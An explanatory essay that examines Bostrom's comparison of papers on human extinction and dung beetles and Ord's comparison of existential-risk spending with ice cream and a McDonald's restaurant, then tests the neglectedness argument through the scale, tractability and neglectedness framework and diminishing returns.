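# The neglectedness argument for existential risk: Bostrom's paper counts and Ord's ice cream

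## What did Bostrom and Ord compare, and what were they arguing?

The neglectedness argument for existential risk is that humanity puts very little work and money into preventing its own destruction, so extra effort would do an unusual amount of good. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord supplied its best-known illustrations while they worked at the University of Oxford. Bostrom compared the number of academic papers on human extinction with the number on dung beetles, and Ord compared what humanity spends on protecting itself with what it spends on ice cream.

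An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Humanity could survive and still lose nearly everything it might have become. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in 2013, sorts existential risks into four classes. Humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a dismal and irreparable form, or reach it in good shape and ruin itself later. Ord's examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a totalitarian world state that nobody can ever overthrow.

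A problem is more neglected the fewer resources it already receives. Calling a problem neglected in this sense doesn't imply that anyone is to blame. A trivial problem that nobody works on is highly neglected, even though there is nothing wrong with ignoring it.

Bostrom and Ord both think the stakes are very large because an existential catastrophe would take away the whole future as well as the present. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ more people could live on it. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation. Ord also gives the loss of the future as his main reason for concern. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at about one in six.

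### Bostrom's bar chart

Bostrom's chart is captioned "Academic prioritization" and counts papers in Scopus, a large database of scholarly literature, as of August 2012. The version in *Global Policy* has four bars, for the search terms "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction", on an axis that runs to 1,000. The dung beetle bar is much taller than the one for human extinction. The search terms are in quotation marks, which make a database search for the exact phrase.

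Some press coverage mentions snowboarding, which is not in that list. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, for instance, gave "dung beetles" and "snowboarding" as Bostrom's examples of less important topics. The word comes from a 2012 draft that Bostrom circulated as "forthcoming". In that draft, the second bar stands for "snowboarding" and the axis runs to 1,200, but the caption, the date and the other three terms are the same as in the published version. Bostrom gave no reason for the change. The taller axis suggests that snowboarding had the highest bar in the draft, in which case the change made the published contrast slightly milder.

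Either version would have supported Bostrom's argument, since he needed only some minor topics with more papers. But the terms were easy to swap, which suggests that he picked them to be memorable. The paper doesn't describe a rule for choosing them, and an insect, a television series and an obscure zinc compound are not a representative sample of what academics study.

The chart comes near the end of the paper, under the heading "Barriers to thought and action". By then Bostrom has argued that reducing existential risk is a dominant priority on many moral theories that add up value across lives. He infers that studying the risks may be very valuable, and then remarks that it is "striking how little academic attention these issues have received" compared with less important topics. He finds the low count surprising because the subject matters so much. He does not use the low count to argue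 that another paper would be valuable.

Much of the section around the chart explains why Bostrom is rather wary of what more money would do. He expects too much of it to go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines can already study with familiar methods, and too little to areas he considers far more important, including machine superintelligence, advanced molecular nanotechnology, totalitarianism and future synthetic biology. Researchers might also drift towards global catastrophes that involve little or no existential risk. Clumsy attempts at prevention could even increase the danger to humanity, for example if governments used speculative threats to excuse aggression or to build oppressive security services.

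Bostrom narrows his claim about academic attention a good deal in note 30. He writes that scholarly treatments of existential risk as such, or even of human extinction, are rare, and he cites four examples published between 1996 and 2009. But he grants that "a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks", or on particular issues relevant to many of them. A climate scientist can model the aftermath of a nuclear war without writing "human extinction", and the fourth bar would not include that paper. It would not include a paper on permanent tyranny either, although permanent tyranny fits Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

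Given the note, the chart measures how often scholars made the end of humanity their subject by name. That number can be tiny even if the literature on its possible causes is large.

### Ord's spending comparisons

Ord (2020) made his comparisons in *The Precipice*, a book for general readers. In the second chapter, *Existential risk*, he argues that governments, academia and civil society all neglect existential risks, and most of the evidence he gives is about money.

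The first comparison concerns engineered pandemics, which Ord ranks among the largest risks. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020) shortly before the book's publication, Ord gives the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty that bans biological weapons, as $1.4 million, "less than the average McDonald's restaurant". According to the book's notes, Ord took the treaty's figure from its own budget documents and used McDonald's annual report for 2018 to calculate that an average restaurant costs about $2.8 million to run, twice as much as the treaty. Wiblin and colleagues added, in a list of surprising facts from the book, that the convention has just four employees. The $1.4 million does not include what individual governments spend on defence against biological attack.

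Ord's second comparison is about spending on artificial intelligence. By his account, as of 2020 the world was spending billions of dollars a year on making AI systems more capable and tens of millions on reducing the existential risk from advanced AI, a ratio of very roughly a hundred to one. Unlike the hamburgers in the McDonald's comparison, which have no bearing on biological weapons, more capable AI is what Ord thinks creates the danger, so the larger sum adds to the risk that the smaller one is meant to reduce.

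Ord admits that exact figures for worldwide spending on existential risk are hard to establish, but says "with confidence" that humanity spends more on ice cream each year "than on ensuring that the technologies we develop do not destroy us". His notes give the size of the ice cream market as about $60 billion in 2018, a figure from the market research firm IMARC. He uses the simplest definition of existential risk spending he can find, which is spending *aimed at* reducing the risk, and estimates it at on the order of $100 million. By those figures, humanity spends about 600 times as much on ice cream.

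Elsewhere in the book, Ord uses a looser upper limit for spending aimed at reducing existential risk, less than a thousandth of one percent of gross world product. World output in 2018 was around $86 trillion, so the limit is about $860 million, and spending on ice cream would still be about seventy times larger. The comparison would therefore hold even if Ord's estimate were far too low. It is much more sensitive to what he counts, because "aimed at" leaves out every dollar that lowers existential risk as a side effect of some other purpose, such as ordinary public health work.

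The wording became looser in retellings, which affects whether the claim is true. The sentence in the book is about technologies that humanity develops. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of* (2020) reported Ord as comparing ice cream with everything humanity spends on preventing an existential catastrophe, including natural ones. At a later seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, Ord said that humanity spends more on ice cream than on "securing our long-term potential", according to Lacey's *NTI Seminar*. Taken literally, this last version is very doubtful, because schools, courts and climate policy all help to secure that potential and cost vastly more than $60 billion. It holds only if listeners supply the narrow meaning from the book's note.

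Ord also has a complaint about research that is more exact than a keyword count. Since 1991, he writes, scientists had published only two models of how a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would affect the climate, although hundreds of missiles remained minutes from launch. He finds the same gap in work on global warming, where scenarios above six degrees get little study. He told Times Higher Education that "a huge amount of work is being done" on climate change, "but only a fraction of it looks at the worst outcomes". This fits with Bostrom's note, as both allow that the surrounding fields can be busy but find little work on the extreme end of each.

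### What the comparisons are meant to prove

People use the beetles and the ice cream to support three claims, and these need different things to be true.

The most modest claim is that humanity does little about existential risk. A count of papers or dollars can support this claim directly if it covers the right ones.

A stronger claim is that humanity has its priorities wrong, which the figures alone can't establish. Few people would be troubled to learn that the world spends more on ice cream than on repairing sundials. The figures support the claim only if existential risk matters far more than its share of attention suggests, and Bostrom and Ord both defend that premise with the argument about the size of the future.

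The third claim is that extra effort would achieve a lot. It concerns marginal impact, which is the good that one more unit of money or work does, given what people already spend. A small existing budget is not obviously a reason to believe this claim, since people sometimes leave a problem alone because nobody knows what to do about it.

Bostrom plainly makes the first two claims. He calls the lack of attention striking and the better-studied topics less important. Popular Science objected on behalf of the other researchers and asked him to leave out "pointless criticism of other legitimate avenues of research" next time. The complaint is only half fair. Bostrom does rank dung beetles below human extinction as a research topic, but he does not propose that anyone write fewer papers about them, and his case would stand if research on human extinction grew while research on everything else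 stayed as it was.

On the third claim he is much more reserved. His arithmetic about a millionth of a percentage point gives the value of reducing risk by that amount, but not the cost, which could be a thousand dollars or a trillion, so it doesn't show what a little more effort would achieve. He makes his advice conditional, saying that altruists would do well to concentrate on existential safety if such work achieves many orders of magnitude more good than the alternatives. He also says that the problem of how to minimise existential risk "has no known solution".

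Ord makes the first two claims too, and he is more specific about what the priorities should be. In the book he proposes that humanity start by spending more on protecting its future than on ice cream, then decide what to do next. At the seminar, according to Lacey, he suggested a commitment starting at 1% of global GDP. On 2018 figures that is around $860 billion a year, or fourteen times the ice cream market and several thousand times his own estimate of current spending. The ice cream comparison cannot justify a proposal of that size. It may persuade someone that $100 million is too little, but it doesn't show whether the right amount is $1 billion or $860 billion, or what the money would be spent on.

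Ord argues in a later chapter of *The Precipice* that neglect makes extra work more valuable. He treats neglectedness there as one of several factors in choosing which risks to work on, and he does not base the argument on the ice cream comparison.

Readers have tended to conflate the steps. The early draft of *Nick Bostrom*, an introduction to Bostrom's work, summarises the 2013 paper partly with the words "Very few people are working on existential risk". This treats a count of papers containing a phrase as a count of people working on a problem, which note 30 gives good reason not to do. Wiblin and colleagues repeated the McDonald's comparison as a surprising fact and, further down the same page, invited readers to talk to 80,000 Hours about how such considerations might affect their career choice. An organisation that advises people on where their work will do the most good has to assume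 something about what one more worker could accomplish, and the budgets of the treaty and the restaurant provide no information about that.

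## Do the comparisons hold up, and are they still true?

The comparisons probably all still hold if read narrowly. The beetle count was always the weakest measure, because it depends so much on the search terms. The ice cream claim holds for money aimed at existential risk, but probably not for all spending that happens to reduce it. The treaty's budget is still smaller than a restaurant's, but it is only a small part of what governments spend on biological threats.

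### Counting papers

On 4 February 2019, someone sceptical of claims based on search-result counts repeated Bostrom's comparison on Google Scholar. The counts cover only work dated 2018 or later, about thirteen months of publishing.

| Search terms | Results since 2018 |
|---|---|
| "dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| "human extinction" | 449 |
| "human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
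| The same three, plus terms for asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma ray bursts | 1,180 |

The beetle search returned four times as many results as "human extinction" alone, and about one and a half times as many as the broadest search for existential risk. But Google Scholar's totals include "citations", which are works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Leaving these out cut the beetle count to 1,080 and hardly changed the broadest search, which then had about a hundred more results than the beetle search.

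The sceptic then read a sample of papers from each search and still concluded that there were more on dung beetles. The dung beetle papers were all about dung beetles, while the others covered various subjects, many of them unrelated to threats to humanity. The other search's lead of a hundred in 1,180 results disappears if more than about one in twelve of its results is irrelevant, and the sceptic's description suggests a much higher proportion. Judging by that description, the conclusion seems right, though it rests on an informal sample with no tally.

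Two further searches show how heavily the result depends on the search terms. Dropping "global" from "global catastrophic risk" nearly closed the gap, but only because insurers use "catastrophic risk" for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" raised the total to more than twice the number of beetle papers, but nearly all the extra papers were about natural history.

Citation counts are another reason to think that the search results overstate the amount of serious work on existential risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), a critical chapter on how scholars study existential risk, gives a combined 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers, which supplied the standard definitions of the term. That is only slightly more than the 940 results that "human extinction" and its two near-synonyms produced in thirteen months. If most of those 940 had been serious work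 on existential risk, the founding papers would probably have more citations.

A phrase search also misses relevant work, as Bostrom's note 30 implies. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. A paper on that danger need not contain any of the phrases in the table. The count therefore includes some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

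Some people have exaggerated the comparison. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote that there are more academic papers on dung beetles than on the fate of *Homo sapiens*. Taken literally, this is almost certainly false, since research on climate change, pandemics and nuclear war all bears on humanity's fate.

The ratio depends mostly on what is chosen for comparison, and no choice is obviously correct. One reader of the 2019 recount wondered whether dung beetles are an unusually popular research subject, and whether the contrast would look less extreme with antelopes or sea urchins. A less popular animal might have had fewer papers than human extinction. The same reader also suggested comparing existential risk, as a whole field, with another whole field such as biology, which would make it look far smaller still.

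The 2012 chart and the 2019 recount are both out of date. Cremer and Kemp call the field "relatively small" but say it has expanded considerably, especially in the ten years before they wrote, which means that much of the growth came after Bostrom made his chart. They mention several popular books, as well as research centres clustered around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The growth of AI safety research has also made the old search terms less useful. A paper on how to tell whether a language model is deceiving its users may be very relevant to existential risk without mentioning extinction. Estimates of the share of AI papers that concern safety also depend on how safety is defined. The share will be small if "safety" means preventing humans from losing control of advanced AI, and much larger if it also covers offensive chatbot replies and self-driving cars that misread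 road signs.

### Counting money

Ord defended the ice cream comparison in Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), a podcast episode recorded after his book came out. He granted that the total spent on existential risk "depends on how you slice it up" and gave climate change as an example. Governments and companies spend a lot on it, but he said most of this money does not go towards the existential scenarios. He repeated his complaint that hardly anyone studies warming above six degrees, and added that most of the existential risk lies there. He concluded that, on "any reasonable accounting", the world spends more on ice cream than on existential risk.

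The narrowest accounting includes only money aimed at existential risk. Ord's book puts this at about $100 million a year, against $60 billion for ice cream. In the interview he gave a lower figure, saying that the community working on existential risk was spending "some small number of millions of dollars per year". He may have had a smaller group in mind or been speaking loosely. The discrepancy matters little here, because both figures are far below spending on ice cream.

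The ice cream comparison would also hold if spending had grown a lot. Cremer and Kemp report that institutions focusing on existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists in total over the years. If the narrow total has grown tenfold since Ord's estimate, to $1 billion a year, ice cream sales at their 2018 level would still be sixty times larger.

Ord's claim is doubtful on the broad accounting, which includes spending that reduces existential risk as a side effect. Ord is right that it would be unfair to count all climate spending as spending on existential risk. But if the world spends $1 trillion a year on climate, a round figure used only for illustration, counting 6% of it would be enough to match the $60 billion spent on ice cream.

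Counting 6% is reasonable for research, where Ord's complaint is fair. Luke Kemp and colleagues likewise called the worst outcomes of climate change "dangerously unexplored" in 2022. Some studies have explored them, including a 2019 model by Schneider, Kaul and Pressel in which very high levels of carbon dioxide break up low clouds and add another eight degrees of warming. A funder can choose between a study of two degrees and a study of eight, so it makes sense to ask which one got the money.

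Cutting emissions is different. A wind farm that replaces a coal plant makes both two degrees and eight degrees of warming less likely, whatever its investors intended. It's hard to see why the second effect shouldn't count. So "any reasonable accounting" is too strong. People spend more on ice cream than on efforts intended to reduce existential risk, but they may well spend less on it than on everything that actually reduces that risk.

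Ord's own ideas imply a higher broad total. In the same interview he described "existential risk factors", which make a catastrophe more likely but would not themselves destroy humanity's future. His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that if the world were sure to avoid such a war for a century, total existential risk would fall by about a tenth, from roughly 16% to 14.5%. Eliminating the risk from asteroids altogether would reduce the total by less.

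On that view, some of what governments spend on diplomacy and peacekeeping reduces existential risk. Military spending is harder to classify. Defenders of nuclear deterrence say it prevents war between great powers, while critics say the weapons are themselves the danger, so the two sides would disagree about whether to add the money to the total or subtract it. This disagreement is a good practical reason for Ord's narrow definition, but anyone who repeats the ice cream claim needs to include that definition.

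#### AI development and AI safety

Ord's comparison within AI needs updating more than the others. He estimated that in 2020 about $100 was spent on making AI more capable for every $1 spent on reducing the existential risk from it. Both sums have grown a lot since. Keeping the same ratio would require $1 billion for safety for every $100 billion spent on developing AI. The hundreds of millions of dollars that Cremer and Kemp report would not cover one year of safety spending at that level, and they were spread across every kind of existential risk. Whether the ratio has improved therefore depends mainly on spending by companies and governments.

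Company spending is difficult to divide between safety and development. Developers use overlapping techniques to train a chatbot to follow instructions and to refuse to help make weapons, and training it to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to control. An accountant could put an engineer who does this work under development, under safety or partly under each, and the choice might change the ratio between the two severalfold. Counts of safety staff have the same problem. Spending on problems that matter only for much more powerful systems is easier to identify and closer to what Ord was trying to measure.

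### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has a larger budget than when Ord compared it with a McDonald's, but still a smaller one than the restaurant's. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), a booklet from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives the annual budget as just over $2.1 million. That is about one and a half times Ord's figure of $1.4 million, and about three quarters of the $2.8 million he gave for the restaurant.

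Member states pay very unequal shares of this cost. According to the booklet, almost two thirds of them pay less than $1,000 a year each, and many poorer countries pay less than $100. With 187 members at the time, about 125 countries together contributed less than $125,000, or 6% of the budget. Even so, several delegations at talks in December 2024 urged members to pay on time and in full, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024), one of a series of independent reports on the treaty's meetings.

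In 2020, Wiblin and colleagues said the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had four employees, but its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, had only three at the time. In late 2022, member states decided to add a fourth, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The Unit appears to have grown again by December 2025, since the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five of its officers and an intern. Voluntary contributions, which pay for work outside the regular budget, may explain the fifth officer.

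Comparing the BWC's budget with a restaurant's is memorable but not very informative. A better comparison is with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Its draft budget for 2025 was €87.6 million (OPCW, 2024), more than forty times the BWC's. Much of the gap comes from what the two treaties require. The OPCW sends out inspectors, whereas the BWC has no international organisation to implement it and no formal system for checking compliance. More money for the present Unit would not turn it into an inspectorate, because member states have never agreed to have one.

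Some governments want to change this. At the December 2024 talks, the United States proposed a lean organisation for the BWC that would cost about half as much as the OPCW. By the American figures, that is around €41 million a year, roughly twenty times the current budget. Sweden and Italy also preferred a small organisation.

The $2.1 million also leaves out voluntary funding for the treaty. UNODA reports that the European Union has given more than €14 million since 2006, mostly to help developing countries meet their obligations. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)* (2026) lists a grant of $4.5 million between March 2026 and March 2029 for work in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. If that is in Canadian dollars, the grant adds about half of the treaty's core budget each year. These contributions are large relative to the core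 budget, but the total is still far below the OPCW's.

The treaty's budget doesn't include what countries spend at home. The convention obliges each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons, which can mean passing laws, licensing laboratories, controlling exports and training customs officers. Many countries also pay for disease surveillance, and some run research programmes on defence against biological attack. More than a hundred members file annual reports with the Unit on such activities. The budget is therefore a poor guide to how much humanity spends on preventing engineered pandemics, though it is a better guide to how much countries are willing to spend together.

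A small budget also doesn't mean that the treaty has achieved little. CBW Events (2026) acknowledges that people often call the treaty weak, but points out that biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century in the way many commentators feared, and gives the treaty a good part of the credit.

### Attention without money

A problem can be short of public attention, research or money without being short of the other two. Existential risk has become much more prominent in politics than it was when Bostrom made his chart. Cremer and Kemp note that the UN Secretary-General has referred to existential risks in major reports on the UN's future, and that Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was prime minister. Heads of government now argue about the risks of AI. But speeches about AI don't fund work on the problem, and research may lag well behind them even after the money arrives, because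 researchers need time to train and to find questions they can answer.

Climate change has had enormous public attention and a great deal of money for years, but research on its most extreme outcomes has remained thin. The subject as a whole is clearly not neglected, but the complaint about research on extreme warming is still reasonable.

The BWC has plenty of diplomatic attention. Its annual meeting in December 2025 drew 119 delegations, and its document list includes 44 working papers. The meeting was scheduled for three days but closed on the first, after delegates failed to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. CBW Events (2025) reported that members had not properly discussed the treaty's budget, or the annual reports of the Unit it pays for, since the 2022 review conference.

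## Why would neglect make extra effort more valuable?

A small budget alone is no reason to expect that more money would achieve much. The usual argument from neglect to priority has three premises:

1. Existential risk is a very large problem.
2. People put few resources into reducing it.
3. Returns diminish, so each further dollar or researcher achieves less than the one before.

If these premises are true, the next dollar or researcher will achieve more on existential risk than on a crowded problem of similar scale and tractability. Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. The premises don't establish that existential risk is as tractable as more crowded problems, so anyone who uses the argument has to defend that separately.

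The problem would be large even if future generations didn't count. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* multiplies a roughly 3% chance of extinction in the next century by a population of 10 billion to get 300 million expected deaths. That is probably more than malaria and the other diseases of poverty will cause over the same period.

The third premise is that extra effort achieves more when the existing budget is small. People tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for those who come later. Mass immunisation of children, for example, is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pay for a great deal of it, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there.

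### The three factors

Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version of this reasoning around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The project became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, put the reasoning into mathematical form, and 80,000 Hours published its own presentation in 2016. It breaks the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

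good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between the second and third, leaving good done per extra dollar.

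Neglectedness is the easiest factor to calculate, since it depends only on the existing budget. One more dollar raises a $100 million budget by a millionth of one percent, but raises a $10 billion budget by only a hundredth of that percentage.

The equation is true by definition because its terms cancel, whether or not returns diminish, so it can't prove that neglected problems are better to work on. A smaller budget always raises neglectedness, but an extra dollar won't do more good if tractability is lower by at least the same factor.

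The factors also have to describe the same problem, so it would be a mistake to combine the whole danger from climate change with only the money spent on studying warming above six degrees. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* recommends counting only deliberate spending on a problem, much as Ord does. Anyone who counts this way then has to lower their estimate of tractability to account for work that helps by accident, because other people will already have tried some of the promising approaches. Otherwise, they will overrate the problem.

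### A worked example

Suppose that solving either of two problems would save a million lives, and that doubling the money spent on either would solve 1% of it. The only difference is that one receives $100 million a year and the other $10 billion.

Suppose one problem receives $100 million and another receives $10 billion, and doubling either budget would save 10,000 lives. The extra money would cost $10,000 per life saved on the first problem and $1 million per life on the second, so it would do 100 times as much good on the neglected problem.

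That result depends on the assumption that doubling either budget achieves the same amount. Returns with this property are logarithmic, and they diminish quickly because each doubling costs twice as much as the last but achieves no more.

Other curves give a smaller advantage. If the good done grows with the square root of spending, it takes four times the money to do twice the good, and an extra dollar does 10 times as much on the neglected problem. If returns are linear, every dollar does the same good and the neglected problem has no advantage. The equation still holds in these cases because tractability changes. With linear returns, a 1% budget increase does 100 times as much on the crowded problem because it is 100 times as much money.

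A single formula covers all these curves. In ABlank's *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* (2024), the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power η (eta). If two causes are otherwise alike but one has a hundredth of the other's budget, an extra dollar there is worth 100 to the power η times as much. Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with an η of 0.375, but by default it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic, which means an η of 1.

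| Returns | η | Advantage of the $100 million problem |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 100 times |
| Square root | 0.5 | 10 times |
| Open Philanthropy's model of GiveWell | 0.375 | About 5.6 times |
| Linear | 0 | None |

The same funder's two assumptions give advantages that differ by a factor of about eighteen. GiveWell mostly recommends health charities in poor countries, and the logarithmic figure is a general default, so neither assumption is a measurement of work on existential risk.

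80,000 Hours also favours logarithmic returns. It uses them in *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, where differences in scale and neglectedness together imply that work on some problems does over 10,000 times as much good as work on others. The organisation suggests acting as if the figure were nearer 1,000, because it sees strong arguments against such a wide spread.

Differences in tractability could offset some of this. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scales, neglectedness can vary by a factor of a million and tractability by a factor of ten thousand. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, thinks tractability actually varies by a factor of only about a hundred to a thousand. If so, and if returns are roughly logarithmic, low tractability will seldom cancel out a very large difference in budget.

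### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt makes the best theoretical case for logarithmic returns in *Areas of endeavour*. He imagines a field with many separate problems, ranging from very easy to very hard. He assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. Solving the easiest ten costs $10 million, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group brings roughly the same benefit for ten times the cost of the group before, which is the logarithmic pattern.

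Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which they work on everything at once. It had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. In this model, extra effort was about a quarter as valuable after 1,000 units of work as after 200. Logarithmic returns would have made it a fifth as valuable, so the model's returns diminished a little more slowly. He suspects the difference is an artefact, because the model runs out of problems while real fields usually keep finding new ones.

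The approximation is weakest near the beginning or end of a field. A strictly logarithmic curve absurdly implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable. Research on some existential risks is still young, and a few breakthroughs might matter far more than everything else, which would break another of Cotton-Barratt's assumptions. His argument makes steeply diminishing returns a reasonable starting guess for existential risk, but a factor of exactly 100 would be far too precise.

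### Where the ice cream and the beetles come in

The only budget in the equation is the one for the problem itself. If ice cream sales halved, an extra dollar spent on preventing engineered pandemics would do as much good as before. Likewise, an extra paper on human extinction would do just as much good if entomologists published twice as many papers on dung beetles.

Ord's comparison within AI is the exception, because the larger sum there adds to the danger and so increases the scale of the problem.

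The ice cream comparison does show that humanity could afford to spend more on existential risk. If it can spend $60 billion a year on frozen desserts, it can afford $1 billion for its own survival. The comparison also suggests that humanity has its priorities wrong, although total spending is a rough guide even to that. Moving a dollar from ice cream to existential risk is an improvement if it would do more good there than the pleasure it now buys, which depends on what the last dollar spent on each achieves.

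Cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the benefits of further spending against its cost, is a better way to test priorities. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a standard analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes such as nuclear wars and pandemics. Their argument doesn't rely on the far future or on Ord's ice cream comparison.

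Ord uses the three factors to set priorities among the risks themselves. According to Weiler and colleagues (2022), in *A critique of The Precipice*, he first asks how the world should ideally divide its resources, and then advises individuals to help move the actual division closer to that ideal. On this approach, a risk with a tiny budget might still be getting more than its share.

Ord proposes that, ideally, each risk would receive money in proportion to its contribution to the total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. This rule follows from logarithmic returns, because an extra dollar is then worth the size of the risk divided by the money already spent on it, and the best division makes that ratio equal for every risk. Weiler and colleagues object that Ord doesn't justify the rule, and that the source they traced it to offers it only as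 a conjecture.

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in a million from asteroids and comets. The rule would therefore give AI three times as much money as engineered pandemics and 100,000 times as much as asteroids and comets. That is hard to accept without considering tractability, because astronomers know how to search for asteroids, but nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe. Weiler and colleagues similarly think scientists understand engineered pandemics better than the risk from AI.

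### Would someone else do it anyway?

A second reason to favour neglected problems is that someone else may well do the work on a crowded one anyway. This reason doesn't depend on diminishing returns, and Donny Feng, who thinks people rely too heavily on neglectedness, treats it as a separate argument.

Suppose a charity needs $1 million and a large foundation will cover whatever other donors don't. A donor who gives the charity $10,000 mainly saves the foundation $10,000. The gift might pay for excellent work, but its real effect is whatever the foundation does with the money it saved. If no such foundation exists, the work that the $10,000 would fund doesn't happen without the donor.

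The value of extra effort depends on what other people will do, and today's budget is only a clue to that. A problem that receives almost nothing now might soon attract billions, so 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are. Someone who has already included future resources in an estimate of neglectedness shouldn't give the problem full credit again because others will ignore it.

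Feng adds that an early gift to an obscure field may draw in other donors, while another gift to a famous one probably won't. This would make the early gift more valuable, though some of those donors might have given later anyway, in which case the gift leads them to give sooner.

The value of extra effort also depends on why others neglect a risk. If every funder spent its money perfectly by its own standards, the last dollar spent on each risk would do equal good by those standards, even if the budgets were unequal. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* includes a model of this kind. A newcomer could then do better only by valuing something the existing funders ignore.

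Defenders of work on existential risk think that existing funders ignore future generations. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* points out that future generations can't vote or buy anything, so politicians and companies have little reason to serve them. 80,000 Hours also endorses a rule of thumb that someone who cares about an issue ten times as much as the average person should expect ten times the impact from working on it, judged by their own values. This explains how good opportunities could remain in a world full of competent funders, but it will persuade only people who share the concern for future generations.

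### How much would Ord spend?

Ord's target is much larger than a few extra dollars. In 2021, Clearer Thinking asked him what share of resources should go to protecting the long-term future, and he said he didn't know. He repeated the ice cream target from his book and added that humanity might then go up to "a percent or a few percent of world product". He ruled out a figure like 90% because he had no idea whether people could spend that much productively.

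He also said it was unclear how quickly returns diminish, which greatly affects his target. Going from his estimate of $100 million a year to the $60 billion ice cream market would take about nine doublings. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling would do as much good as the last, but an extra dollar at the ice cream level would do only 1/600 as much good as it does now. Reaching 1% of world output would take fewer than four further doublings and cost another $800 billion a year. If returns follow a square root, an extra dollar at the ice cream level would still do about 1/24 as much good as now.

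Because returns diminish steeply, the next dollar is very valuable, but the case for spending the last few hundred billion dollars is weaker. Spending that much could still be worthwhile if the stakes are as large as Ord believes.

Ord was more definite about small sums. With another million dollars, he would mainly fund research, because there was so little of it. He thought work on peace and security could probably absorb $100 million a year. But he said large foundations were already having trouble finding good ways to spend their money on existential risk, and people in the field had not been asking how to spend $1 billion or $10 billion a year.

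## When is neglect a poor guide?

People sometimes ignore a problem for a good reason, such as having found that it hardly matters or that nothing they could do would help. A small budget is then a sign that more money would achieve little, but the neglectedness argument depends on the opposite being true.

### What other funders know

A funder is most likely to misread neglect when other funders share its values and know the options well, because the problems they leave unfunded may not deserve any money.

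Real funders have incomplete knowledge, but they may know more than a newcomer about how tractable a problem is. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good on a $100 million problem as on an otherwise identical $10 billion one. But funders may have given the second problem more money because they know that doubling its budget achieves more. If doubling achieves 10 times as much there, the neglected problem's advantage falls from 100 to 10, and if it achieves 100 times as much, the advantage disappears. A newcomer who doesn't know this, and judges the two problems equally tractable, will overrate the neglected one.

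The neglectedness argument is therefore much stronger if people neglect existential risk for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do. Bostrom gives several such reasons. The main one is that safety from existential catastrophe is a global public good: everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay, so everyone is tempted to leave the cost to others. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people could spend $1 billion on a safety measure worth $10 billion to people alive today. Its citizens would get $400 million of the benefit, so a government that cared only about them would refuse. Bostrom adds that even a world government would spend too little, because most of the beneficiaries haven't been born and can't pay for their own existence, though they would gladly do so.

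He also thinks that people's moral feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers at stake, and that few institutions can prepare well for a disaster they have never seen. Governments usually learn from their failures, which would be impossible after an extinction. Ord gives similar explanations in *The Precipice*, and adds that politicians seldom look far beyond the next election.

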